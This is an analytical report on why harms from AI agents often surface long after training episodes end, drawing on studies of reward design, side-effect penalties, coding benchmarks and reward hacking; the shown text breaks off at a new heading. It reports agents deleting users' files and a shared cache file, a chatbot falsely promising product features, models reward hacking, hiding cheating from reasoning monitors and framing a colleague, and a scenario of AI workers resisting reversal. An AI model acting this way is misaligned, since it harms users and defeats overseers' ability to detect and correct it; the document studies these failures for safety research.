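The delay before a harm often depends on how long people use a piece of work rather than how long it took to make. A mistake in a script that someone runs once will probably show the same day. A payroll system may run for decades, and nobody may notice an error in its pension calculations until an employee retires. The same applies to bridges, drug trials and housing policies. If companies move agents from scripts to payroll systems, the delay before harm could grow much faster than the time each job takes.

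For example, suppose that harms from one-hour jobs take a day on average to appear, and harms from 40-hour jobs take a year. The job is 40 times as long but the delay is 365 times as long, so the delay grows as job length to the power of about 1.6. These numbers are invented, but the power can easily exceed 1 when the longer job produces something that lasts.

Agents' speed adds to the problem. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu et al., 2026) tested agents on 20 large software projects, such as building a C compiler or a working copy of the messaging service Slack. Each project would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, but the agent gets only 2 to 10. If a disk failed in week three, a person spending ten weeks on one of these projects would still be working on it and would have to deal with the missing backups, while an agent would have finished on the first day.

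In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) makes a broader argument that supports the same conclusion. Christiano expects AI to cause a slow catastrophe in which society pursues goals that are easy to measure at the expense of more important ones that are hard to measure. *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, which summarizes the argument, gives positive feedback from an operator as an example of an easily measured goal. In this scenario, training on such goals works well at first, and most people become much richer. The damage comes after AI systems have taken over important work such as law enforcement, manufacturing and running companies.

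Results that appear within an episode are among the easiest to measure. For example, an agent that manages a city's water supply and is rewarded for low costs and few complaints this month could do well by putting off the replacement of old pipes. A more capable agent would find more savings of this kind, and the resulting costs might come ten years later.

The argument depends on AI widening the gap between the two kinds of goal, because people also find measurable goals easier to pursue, and companies put off maintenance without any help from AI. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* says the claim is that this gap is much larger for machine-learning models than for people and their institutions, so more powerful AI would push the measurable goals past the point where they still match what people want. The essay's author doubts that this is likely enough to worry about, but doesn't consider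 any of the objections decisive.

Even if Christiano is right, the argument doesn't show that *b* is above 1. It implies that slow harms will make up a growing share of the total, which could happen just because training removes the quick ones. In the earlier example, an even mix of one-hour and 30-day mistakes has a mean delay of about 15 days. If training prevents 90% of the quick mistakes, the mean delay of the remaining harms rises to about 27 days, even though the agent causes less harm and its slow mistakes are no slower.

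Long delays may also make harms harder to correct once people notice them. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". By the time people noticed the harm, most of the workers would be AI systems that didn't want it reversed, and people might not be able to reverse it. A developer could still penalise the harm in the next round of training, but only if people still controlled the training.

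### Why delays might grow slowly

An agent with a bigger job can still make small mistakes that show up immediately, such as breaking the build, emailing the wrong person or leaving a digit out of a price. Bigger jobs add delayed harms to these immediate ones, so the average delay can rise sharply even as longer episodes include a larger share of all harms.

Suppose all of an agent's harms start with a mean delay of 8 hours. When episodes grow from 8 hours to 72, half of the harms keep that delay and the other half take 30 days on average. The overall mean delay rises to about 15 days, or 45 times as long, giving a *b* of 1.7. Coverage rises from 37% to 47%, because the longer episode catches nearly all of the quick half. If the delays instead followed a single exponential distribution with the same overall mean, coverage would fall to about 9%. The slow half remains almost entirely uncovered,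 so someone relying on an average *b* can underestimate overall coverage and still miss a serious gap.

Some delays also get shorter as agents get faster. A missing file does harm when a later task needs it, and if agents complete tasks ten times as quickly, that task may come ten times sooner. The same is partly true of the damage coding agents leave for later maintenance, because it appears when somebody next changes the code. But faster agents don't bring forward a disk failure, an employee's retirement or the end of a customer's contract.

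Monitoring can help with harms that have happened but gone unnoticed. A company that checks its records every night will discover lost invoices sooner than one that waits for a customer to dispute a bill. However, a one-off improvement in monitoring shortens all the delays without changing how fast they grow. If *b* is 1.5, every ninefold increase in episode length makes the mean delay three times as long relative to the episode. Monitoring that cuts all delays to a third would cancel out one such increase, but coverage would fall again with the next. To lower *b*, monitoring would have to keep improving as the jobs get bigger.

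A simulated clock can make a larger difference. If a simulation runs 100 times faster than real time, an eight-hour episode covers 800 simulated hours, or about 33 days. For harms with a mean delay of 30 days, coverage rises from 0.6% to 40%. A developer could then lengthen episodes, in simulated time, much faster than the delays grow. But the simulation has to include the harm, and designers know least about the consequences of the newest kinds of work.

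Companies may also be slow to give agents work with long-lasting effects. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, says that reinforcement learning is less useful for work such as picking a research direction, where success is hard to define or takes a long time to see. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. If agents stay worse at work whose results take years to judge, companies have a reason to keep that work for people.

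That restraint works only if companies can see that the agent is worse. METR's staff could judge a proposed evaluation by reading it. A city council may have no quick way to judge an agent's plan for the city's water pipes, and could adopt it because the first year's savings look good.

### Delays in real software projects

With security flaws, the delay before harm may have little to do with the size of the job. A flaw does no harm until an attacker finds it, and a one-line mistake in a small fix can stay hidden as long as a weakness in a large design. So *b* could be low here, but episodes of a few hours would still miss most of the harm, because the delays may already be very long. Better tools for finding flaws could shorten the delays, whether attackers or defenders use the tools first.

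The evidence is better for code that becomes harder to work with. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened to open-source projects after they adopted Cursor. The researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects with a Cursor configuration file, and used the date the file first appeared as the adoption date. They found 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

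Projects that adopt a new tool may already be growing faster than others. To allow for this, the researchers matched them with 1,380 projects that had the same main programming language and a similar recent history of activity but didn't adopt Cursor. They then compared how each group changed over time:

effect = change in adopting projects − change in similar projects without Cursor

This difference-in-differences design assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths if nobody had adopted Cursor. The researchers couldn't test that directly, but the groups did follow similar paths in the months before adoption.

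In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months. On average, warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both were still higher six months after adoption. Much of both increases came from the projects having more code. After allowing for the projects' size and pace, He and colleagues still estimate that Cursor made the code about 9% more complex.

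The researchers also found that when a project's complexity rose, developers added less code the following month. An episode of a few hours would miss this kind of delayed harm. If the slowdown came two months later on average, an eight-hour episode would capture about 0.3% of it. But complexity doesn't explain the whole slowdown. By their estimate, complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel out the gain in speed, and it rose far less than that. They suspect that many developers also got frustrated with Cursor and used it less.

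A grader could measure code complexity at the end of an ordinary episode instead of waiting for the slowdown. That might not be reliable, since standard complexity scores in the paired maintenance benchmarks didn't predict which agent-written code would make the next task fail.

The study's main weakness is that a configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, not how much the project used it. The effects on quality were larger when the researchers looked only at projects where Cursor users wrote most of the code, which supports their interpretation. Some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the results don't compare AI with no AI. Company projects may also differ, because companies often require code reviews that volunteers skip.

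The results suggest that the problems caused by AI-written code can last for months, but they don't show whether the delays before harm are growing. He et al. checked whether the pattern changed after Cursor released its agent, which works more independently than the earlier tool, and the main results were the same. This is weak evidence against a rapid increase in delays, because they compared the size of the effects and not how long the effects took to appear.

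### Jobs can grow while episodes stay short

Agents can learn to do long jobs without training on them. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an open model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding tasks, none comparable in length to the projects in SWE-Marathon. The reward was the share of requested features that worked, but it dropped to zero if the agent broke anything the existing tests covered. Rollouts that hit a length limit did not count in training.

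The trained model completed 5 of SWE-Marathon's 20 projects, compared with 1 before training. With so few projects, this gain of 20 percentage points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −3 to 42 points). But the model improved on all six benchmarks the researchers tried, including a gain of 14.6 points on command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, and chance is unlikely to explain the pooled improvement.

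A set of working habits seems to have transferred. One SWE-Marathon project was to write a program that decompresses files, with no reference program to check it against. The trained model first wrote a compressor so that it could create test files and see whether its decompressor recovered the originals. It could have learned to check its work this way on a task of any length.

The jobs companies give to agents can therefore become longer than the episodes that trained them. If episodes stay at 8 hours while the mean delay before harm rises from 8 hours to 24, coverage falls from 37% to 15%. A developer who gets good results on long projects by training on short episodes also has less reason to pay for longer episodes.

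The model can take this into account by splitting *b* into two powers:

*b* = *a* × *c*

Here, *a* is the power at which delays grow with the length of the job, measured in human working time, and *c* is the power at which jobs grow with episode length. If developers always trained agents on jobs as long as those they do at work, and agents' speed relative to people stayed the same, *c* would be 1. It rises above 1 if jobs grow faster than episodes:

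*c* = doubling time of episode length ÷ doubling time of job length

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how fast job length could be growing. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported a 50% time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests included few tasks that long. METR has since added longer tasks and published new results in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly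 every 3.6 months.

Suppose the length of training episodes doubles every 7.2 months. Job length would then double twice in the time that episode length doubles once, so *c* would be 2. Delays would outgrow episodes if *a* were above 0.5, meaning that a job four times as long has delays more than twice as long. Developers have published too few episode lengths to show how fast episodes are growing.

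The estimated doubling time of METR's horizon is more reliable than the horizon itself, which is useful because *c* depends only on growth rates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

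Progress can be harder at some task lengths than at others even when the doubling time is steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more regularly with task length.

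The larger uncertainty is whether companies' jobs for agents grow as fast as METR's horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. One projection for September 2026 is that agents will complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. Naam calculates that this length is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' figures are roughly 12 minutes and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

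If Naam is right, *c* may be much lower than METR's trend suggests. But companies can give an agent a job before it is 80% reliable. They may hand over a week's work that the agent gets right half the time and have a person check the result. Those checks are most likely to miss the faults that take longest to appear.

### Data that would estimate *b*

To measure *b*, a researcher would need to know when each harmful action happened, when its harm showed and how long the training episodes were for that version of the agent. With two versions, the estimate would be

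*b* = log(new mean delay ÷ old mean delay) ÷ log(new episode length ÷ old episode length)

For example, if episode length rose from 4 hours to 12 and the mean delay rose from two days to ten, *b* would be about 1.5. Recording the size of each job as well would allow separate estimates of *a* and *c*, which call for different responses. If *c* is high, developers are training on jobs much shorter than the ones agents do, and longer episodes could correct that. If *a* is high, delays grow faster than job size, so even episodes that kept pace with the jobs would capture less and less of the harm.

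Software companies already have much of the information needed to measure these delays. When a programmer fixes a bug, the project's history usually shows who wrote the faulty lines and when. If companies labelled the lines that agents wrote, researchers could measure the time from each mistake to the bug report. Records of outages and customer complaints could provide similar dates for harms outside the code. AI developers would also have to publish the length of their training episodes, in hours, for each version of an agent.

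The estimates could easily be too low, because the slowest harms from recent versions haven't appeared yet. Suppose researchers follow each action for 30 days. If the true mean delay is 30 days, the harms they see will have an average delay of about 12.5 days. If the true mean for a newer version is 180 days, that average will be about 14.6 days. A sixfold increase in the true delay would therefore raise the observed average by only about two days.

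Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they have methods that account for these unfinished cases. Agents are harder to assess because nobody knows which of the actions that have caused no harm so far are mistakes. A low number of harms after 30 days could mean that the new version makes few mistakes or that its mistakes take longer to cause harm. Engineers could help distinguish the two by inspecting a random sample of each version's work and counting the mistakes they can recognise, including those that have not yet caused harm.

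## Can training reward predicted consequences instead of waiting for them?

A grader that requires intact backups penalises an agent for deleting them, without waiting for a disk to fail. The prediction that an action will cause harm can come from a rule, a simulation or, in a method called MONA, an overseer who considers the action's likely later effects.

If the harm is uncertain, the grader can subtract its expected cost:

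penalty = chance that the action causes the harm × cost of the harm

Suppose a server's disk has a 1% chance of failing in the next year, and losing the invoices would cost the company $200,000. Deleting the backups then has an expected cost of $2,000. If training waited for real outcomes, about 99 in 100 deletions would get no penalty and one would get a huge penalty. If training used the predicted cost instead, every deletion would get the same small penalty, so the algorithm wouldn't need thousands of rollouts to detect the effect.

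A small penalty may still be too weak at first. In the earlier disk-space example, eight of 16 rollouts fail, two compress log files and six delete the backups. If the grader subtracts *p* from the reward for each deletion, the mean reward is (8 − 6*p*)/16. A deletion scores 1 − *p*, which is below the mean only if *p* is more than 0.8. With a penalty of 0.5, training would still make deletion more likely, because deletion scores higher than failing. Once the agent always frees the space, any penalty puts deletion below the mean, as long as some rollouts compress the logs instead.

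### Showing raters a simulated outcome

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rating given at the end of a conversation already contains a prediction, because the rater has to guess how the advice will turn out. A chatbot can therefore raise its rating by giving better advice or by making the rater too optimistic about the advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to remove the reward for false optimism.

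Their main test is a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask. Each training example has four steps:

1. The chatbot answers the customer's questions.
2. A simulated customer decides what to buy.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the outcome, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
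4. A simulated rater sees the outcome and compares the chatbot's service with another version.

For comparison, the researchers also trained chatbots on ratings given before the outcome. They measured how well the advice served customers with a score they call true utility:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

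A small chatbot trained on immediate ratings finished with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. In one example, it told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on simulated outcomes instead lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in each way. The participants rated the service, found out whether any product they had bought met their requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers calculated the regret rate from these choices.

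| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A chatbot that talked every customer out of buying would have had a true utility of 0, so the 0.43 can't come from caution alone.

The world model doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. It isn't given the conversation, so its errors don't depend on what the chatbot says, and the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome with a sales pitch. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, true utility was 0.12, still far better than with immediate ratings.

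That separation is harder to maintain for an agent that acts. To predict what will happen to a server, a world model needs information about the server's contents, and the agent controls those contents. An agent could delete the backups and falsely state in a file that copies exist elsewhere. The world model could also make systematic errors. If it always predicted that the disk would survive, the agent would learn that backups don't matter.

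The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees *N* simulated steps after the conversation, the error in comparing two chatbots' value to the user is at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, the maximum error falls by about 63% with every 100 extra steps. But the guarantee relies on discounting. If each step is a simulated minute, the formula gives almost no weight to a loss three weeks later.

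In the shop, the outcome is just whether the product has the feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to the world model may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages. The loss of the invoices is one such consequence because it depends on several later events.

### Keeping future tasks possible

Instead of simulating a particular outcome, a developer can reward an agent for leaving its environment in a state where it could still do other things. In the method that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, propose, the agent gets an extra reward when it finishes its current task:

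extra reward = β × average of γ^(steps needed) over possible future tasks

A future task that is already complete contributes 1, and one the agent has made impossible contributes 0. The setting β controls how much future tasks matter compared with the current one. The agent also gets a small fraction of this reward at earlier steps. It never has to carry out the future tasks, because the algorithm only estimates how long they would take.

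With the backups in place, restoring an invoice on the server might take 20 steps. If γ is 0.99, that task contributes 0.99^20, or about 0.82. Once the backups are deleted, it contributes nothing, even if the disk never fails during the episode.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves around a grid. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Neither route lets the agent return to the exact starting state. A reward for being able to return there, like the one in the 2017 robot experiments, is therefore the same for both routes, so the agent takes the shorter one. The future-task reward is higher for the longer route, because some of the possible future tasks involve moving the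 box.

The basic version has a serious flaw: it can reward an agent for interfering with what other people do. In another gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. Eating the sushi makes any future task involving it impossible, so the agent gains reward by taking the sushi off the belt, and it did this in every episode of the experiment. A server agent with the same reward might stop a colleague from erasing old customer records, even if the law required the company to erase them.

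To prevent this, the researchers compare the agent's state with a baseline, the state that would have resulted from a default course of action such as doing nothing. Each future task now contributes

γ^(the larger of the steps needed from the agent's state and from the baseline state)

If the person would have eaten the sushi anyway, tasks involving it are impossible from the baseline state, so they contribute nothing, whatever the agent does. With the baseline, the agent left the sushi alone but still avoided trapping the box, because the box would have been movable if the agent had done nothing.

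For delayed harms, it matters when the baseline starts. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to leave a house to reach a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. If the algorithm compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, the agent gets a penalty for opening the door. But once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. If the baseline is instead doing nothing from the start of the episode, the vase stays intact in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door. An agent that pauses nightly backups during a software update faces a similar choice about whether to turn them back on.

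It is often unclear what "doing nothing" means for a real agent, and Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline open. If a company has put an agent in charge of its backups, for example, doing nothing would cause harm. The proof that a baseline removes the incentive to interfere also applies only to environments without chance events.

The method is also hard to scale. In a gridworld with three boxes and three coins, the exact calculation ran out of memory. An approximate version reduced side effects from three per episode to about one. A server has far more possible states, and most random arrangements of its files don't correspond to any task that anyone would want done. The developer would therefore have to choose realistic future tasks, and might not think to include restoring an invoice. Even a good list would miss some harms, such as overcharging a customer, because they don't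 prevent the agent from doing any of its later tasks.

### Checking for damage before the episode ends

Some delayed harms leave signs that a grader can check immediately. Broken tests are a good example in software. Pan and colleagues found that when agents' code passed all the earlier tests, it caused little measurable trouble in later tasks.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVE*, included such a check in training. They built 3,200 coding tasks, each combining several related changes from a real project's history, and used this reward:

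reward = 0.5 × progress adjusted for dependencies + 0.25 × full solution + 0.15 × share of new tests passed − 0.1 × regressions

A regression is a test that passed before the agent's changes and fails afterwards. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the full reward, including the penalty, had a regression rate of 1.8%, compared with 4.7% when trained without the penalty. The penalty did not measurably reduce the share of benchmark tasks the model solved, which was 12.7% with it and 12.4% without it.

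However, another version got a reward only for passing new tests, with no penalty for regressions, and its regression rate stayed below 2.3%. The penalty therefore can't fully explain the low rates. All versions started from a model trained on example runs, and Li and colleagues had discarded every example with a regression. The remaining examples may already have taught the model to keep old tests passing.

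The weight of 0.1 is also small. In the disk-space example, deletion would still score far better than failure after a penalty that small. Mehta and colleagues' coding experiments used a much stricter rule, under which the agent lost its whole reward for any such break.

Passing tests can also be misleading. In one benchmark task in *WEAVE*, the agent had to add a column to a database, update the code that reads it, and update two parts of a web application that use the data. The agent updated only the two parts of the web application. The tests for those two parts used a fake database, so the agent passed 7 of the 12 tests even though the feature couldn't have worked for a real user.

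To correct for this, the researchers limit the credit for each part of a task:

credit for a part = the smaller of its share of tests passed and the lowest credit among the parts it depends on

By this measure, the agent scored 0 instead of 58%. Across 16 combinations of model and software, the share of tests passed averaged 10.5 percentage points higher than the adjusted score. The adjustment works only when somebody has mapped which parts depend on which, as Li and colleagues did from each project's history.

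The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits a user had made while the model was working. For instance, an agent might see unfamiliar changes in a file and restore its own version, wiping out the user's work. To make this kind of damage visible in training, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not undoing them.

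This puts both the user and the loss of their work inside the episode. The grade doesn't depend on whether the user would have noticed the loss that day or a month later. On OpenAI's test of whether models avoid destructive actions, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75. GPT-5.2-Codex, trained in the same way, scored 0.76, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025).

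OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training for the next model, along with new instructions in the company's command-line tool for the model to ask the user about conflicting edits. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thezvi reports that the score then rose to 0.88 and notes that this still leaves a 12% failure rate.

These scores don't show how much the simulated user helped, because each model differs from the previous one in other ways and OpenAI doesn't compare the same model with and without the training. The reward could also teach the wrong lesson, for example when the user's edit introduces a bug and undoing it may be the most helpful thing to do.

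### Estimating long-run effects from past data

Online companies had a similar problem before anyone trained language-model agents. Showing more ads brings in money immediately, but people who see poor ads may gradually learn to ignore all ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google studied this effect in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015).

Google researchers showed two groups of users different ads for a long period, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked had to come from what users had learned. The researchers used these experiments to build a model that predicts the long-run effect from measures available straight away, including ad quality. Partly as a result, Google halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages.

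An AI developer could do the same with past accidents. If companies recorded which agent actions led to data loss or customer complaints, the developer could train a model to predict those harms from the state of a server at the end of an episode, then subtract a penalty for the predicted harm from the reward.

Google had good conditions for this because it had a huge number of users, could assign them to groups at random, and was asking the same question repeatedly. Serious accidents with agents are much rarer, and agents' work changes quickly. Google's staff were also choosing among a modest number of designs, whereas a training algorithm tries thousands of rollouts and reinforces whatever scores well. The algorithm is therefore much more likely to find actions whose consequences are predicted wrongly.

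### Harms that no measure covers

Even in software, where automatic checks are easiest, developers leave a lot out of the reward. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and found that rewards typically cover only part of what makes software good. A program can pass its tests and still have a security flaw or be hard for people to understand. Developers often have no reliable test for security flaws, so they tend to base the reward on labelled examples of known ones. An agent may then lose no reward for introducing a flaw unlike those examples.

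Agents can lose a user's files in many ways. In July 2026, *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) discussed cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files. OpenAI explained that the model, running with full access to the computer, had tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder and had deleted the real one by mistake. A reward for keeping a user's recent edits doesn't directly address that error, because no conflicting edit is involved.

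OpenAI had found signs of the problem before release, when its internal simulations showed destructive behaviour at a rate of 0.019% for Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also reported that Sol tended to assume an action was allowed unless someone had explicitly prohibited it. Training on a list of specific penalties could encourage that habit, since the agent isn't penalised for anything missing from the list. A developer could add the home-directory mistake now, but only because it has already happened.

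### When training breaks the prediction

A measure can predict a harm accurately before training and poorly afterwards. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people or programs aim for it. A shopper's satisfaction may normally be a reasonable guide to whether a purchase will work out, but in experiments by Liang and colleagues, satisfaction rose steadily during training on immediate ratings while true utility fell.

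The gap also depended on the training method. DPO, which trained the chatbot on a fixed set of comparisons, produced a satisfaction rating of 0.95 and a true utility of −0.51. PPO, which kept generating new conversations and adjusting the chatbot based on their scores, produced a rating of 0.97 and a true utility of −0.71. Compared with DPO, PPO barely raised satisfaction but left customers considerably worse off. This fits the idea that a more active search finds more ways to please customers without helping them, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

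A grader that checks for a backup folder on the server could teach an agent to keep an empty one. A better grader would restore a file from the backup, but the agent might then learn to back up only the files that the grader usually restores. The grader could prevent that by choosing files at random. Even then, a backup stored on the same disk as the originals would pass, and it would be lost if the disk failed.

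Developers can look for such failures by following a random sample of an agent's real work and comparing the outcomes with the grader's predictions. This takes as long as the harm takes to appear, so results on slow harms would mostly arrive after training had ended. Developers can use those results to correct the grader for a later model, but by then companies may be using agents for different work.

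## Does caution learned from penalised harms extend to unpenalised ones?

No grader penalises every harm. This matters less if penalising an agent for one kind of harm also makes it careful about other kinds. If it doesn't, developers have to find and penalise each harm separately, including slow ones that nobody has seen yet.

### What transfer would be worth

The simple model of coverage can include this with two more numbers. Let *c* be coverage and *r* the share of covered harm that training removes. Let *g* be the transfer, meaning the percentage reduction in uncovered harm divided by the percentage reduction in covered harm. Then

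remaining harm = 1 − *r* × (*c* + *g* × (1 − *c*))

In an earlier example, a 72-hour episode had coverage of 22%. If training removes 90% of the covered harm, the total that remains depends heavily on *g*:

| Transfer (*g*) | Harm remaining |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 94% |
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 10% |

Even a transfer of 0.1 reduces harm as much as raising coverage from 22% to 30% with no transfer, since both leave 73% of the harm. A negative *g* means that training makes the agent more careless about unpenalised harms, which could happen if causing them raises its score.

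### Two lessons from the same penalty

Suppose a grader penalises an agent for deleting a server's backups. The agent might learn to check whether anyone could need a file before deleting it, or it might learn only to leave backups alone. Either way, it compresses log files instead in all 16 rollouts and gets full marks every time. Since the scores are identical, the algorithm has no signal to favour one lesson over the other.

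The difference would show on a server where something other than backups takes up the space. The security company Gray Swan tests agents in a similar situation. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. An agent that had learned to check before deleting would probably have left the file alone or asked about it, but one that had learned only to protect backups would have had no reason to.

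If developers penalise many kinds of damage, a model may also become cautious about kinds they don't penalise, because one general habit of checking may be easier to learn than a separate rule for each kind. This is especially so for a model already trained on text that explains why people keep backups. But checking takes extra steps, and some developers, such as Cursor, subtract reward for extra steps, so a model that checks only for penalised damage would lose less reward.

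If an unpenalised harm increases reward during training, as refusing refunds would in Vending-Bench, an agent that has learned general care also scores slightly lower than one that has learned to avoid only the penalised harms. Training then gradually weakens general care. Harms that never come up in training don't create this pressure, so general care is more likely to extend to them.

An agent could also learn to be careful only when someone seems to be checking. Someone is always checking during training, so an agent that learned this would also receive full reward.

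### Rewarded cheating can spread

Most research on this kind of transfer is about bad habits. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's training environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. The models cheated by reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the grader to get a high score without doing the task properly. Outsiders couldn't check the result directly because they had neither the models' weights nor the environments.

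*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with four open models. The researchers trained the models on programming problems with a grader that had three deliberate weaknesses. In one version, the prompt described the weaknesses and told the model not to exploit them. In the other, the prompt didn't mention them, but the researchers had first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described the cheats. They also trained comparison models in the same way, but with the weaknesses removed from the grader.

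When the prompt described the cheats, all four models learned to use them in most runs, even though they were told not to. The grader didn't enforce that instruction, and the reward outweighed it. A developer who tells an agent to protect customers but scores only its profit may get a similar result.

The spread to other behaviour was much less consistent. Among the runs that learned to cheat after reading the documents, overall misalignment rates ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague. One small model did so 65% of the time, but its comparison version had also become more misaligned, so cheating may not explain all of its score. For two of the larger models, the documents alone raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, three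 models became more misaligned and the largest became less so.

According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic found the effect again in a study published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. So *g* could well be negative when a harmful shortcut earns reward, though the open-model results suggest that this depends on the model and the training.

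Penalising a shortcut can teach a model to hide its cheating instead of stopping. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read the model's reasoning and lowered its reward for cheating. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that penalising only a model's final actions could also teach it to hide its cheating, and that the hidden cheating extended to tasks it had not trained on.

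### Habits that last as long as the conversation

Vaid's own experiments involved no training. Agents got programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

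After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated. Vaid then gave agents a second problem without showing them any teammates' work. In the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated again if they had seen the accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those who had seen nothing on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

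Most of the carry-over was therefore in the conversation, since the model's weights never changed. If training continues the same conversation from task to task, a shortcut that works in the first task may encourage more shortcuts later, and a reward for the whole sequence would then reinforce the pattern. Starting each task in a fresh session would remove most of this effect.

Carry-over didn't happen in every set-up. Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents in which no work was marked as accepted. Cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

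Another experiment shows that agents respond strongly to information about what the checker accepts. When lone agents were told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents who worked in teams, were not told this and saw no earlier work, 4 of 68 cheated. Both groups had the same rule against cheating, but the first seems to have treated a description of the checker as permission.

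News of a penalty had a weaker effect. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Training on penalties would probably work better than reading about them, because it changes the weights. Still, most agents copied the cheat even after reading that it had been penalised, so the result gives little reason to expect that one known penalty will make an agent cautious about a different harm.

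Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### Knowing that an action is harmful

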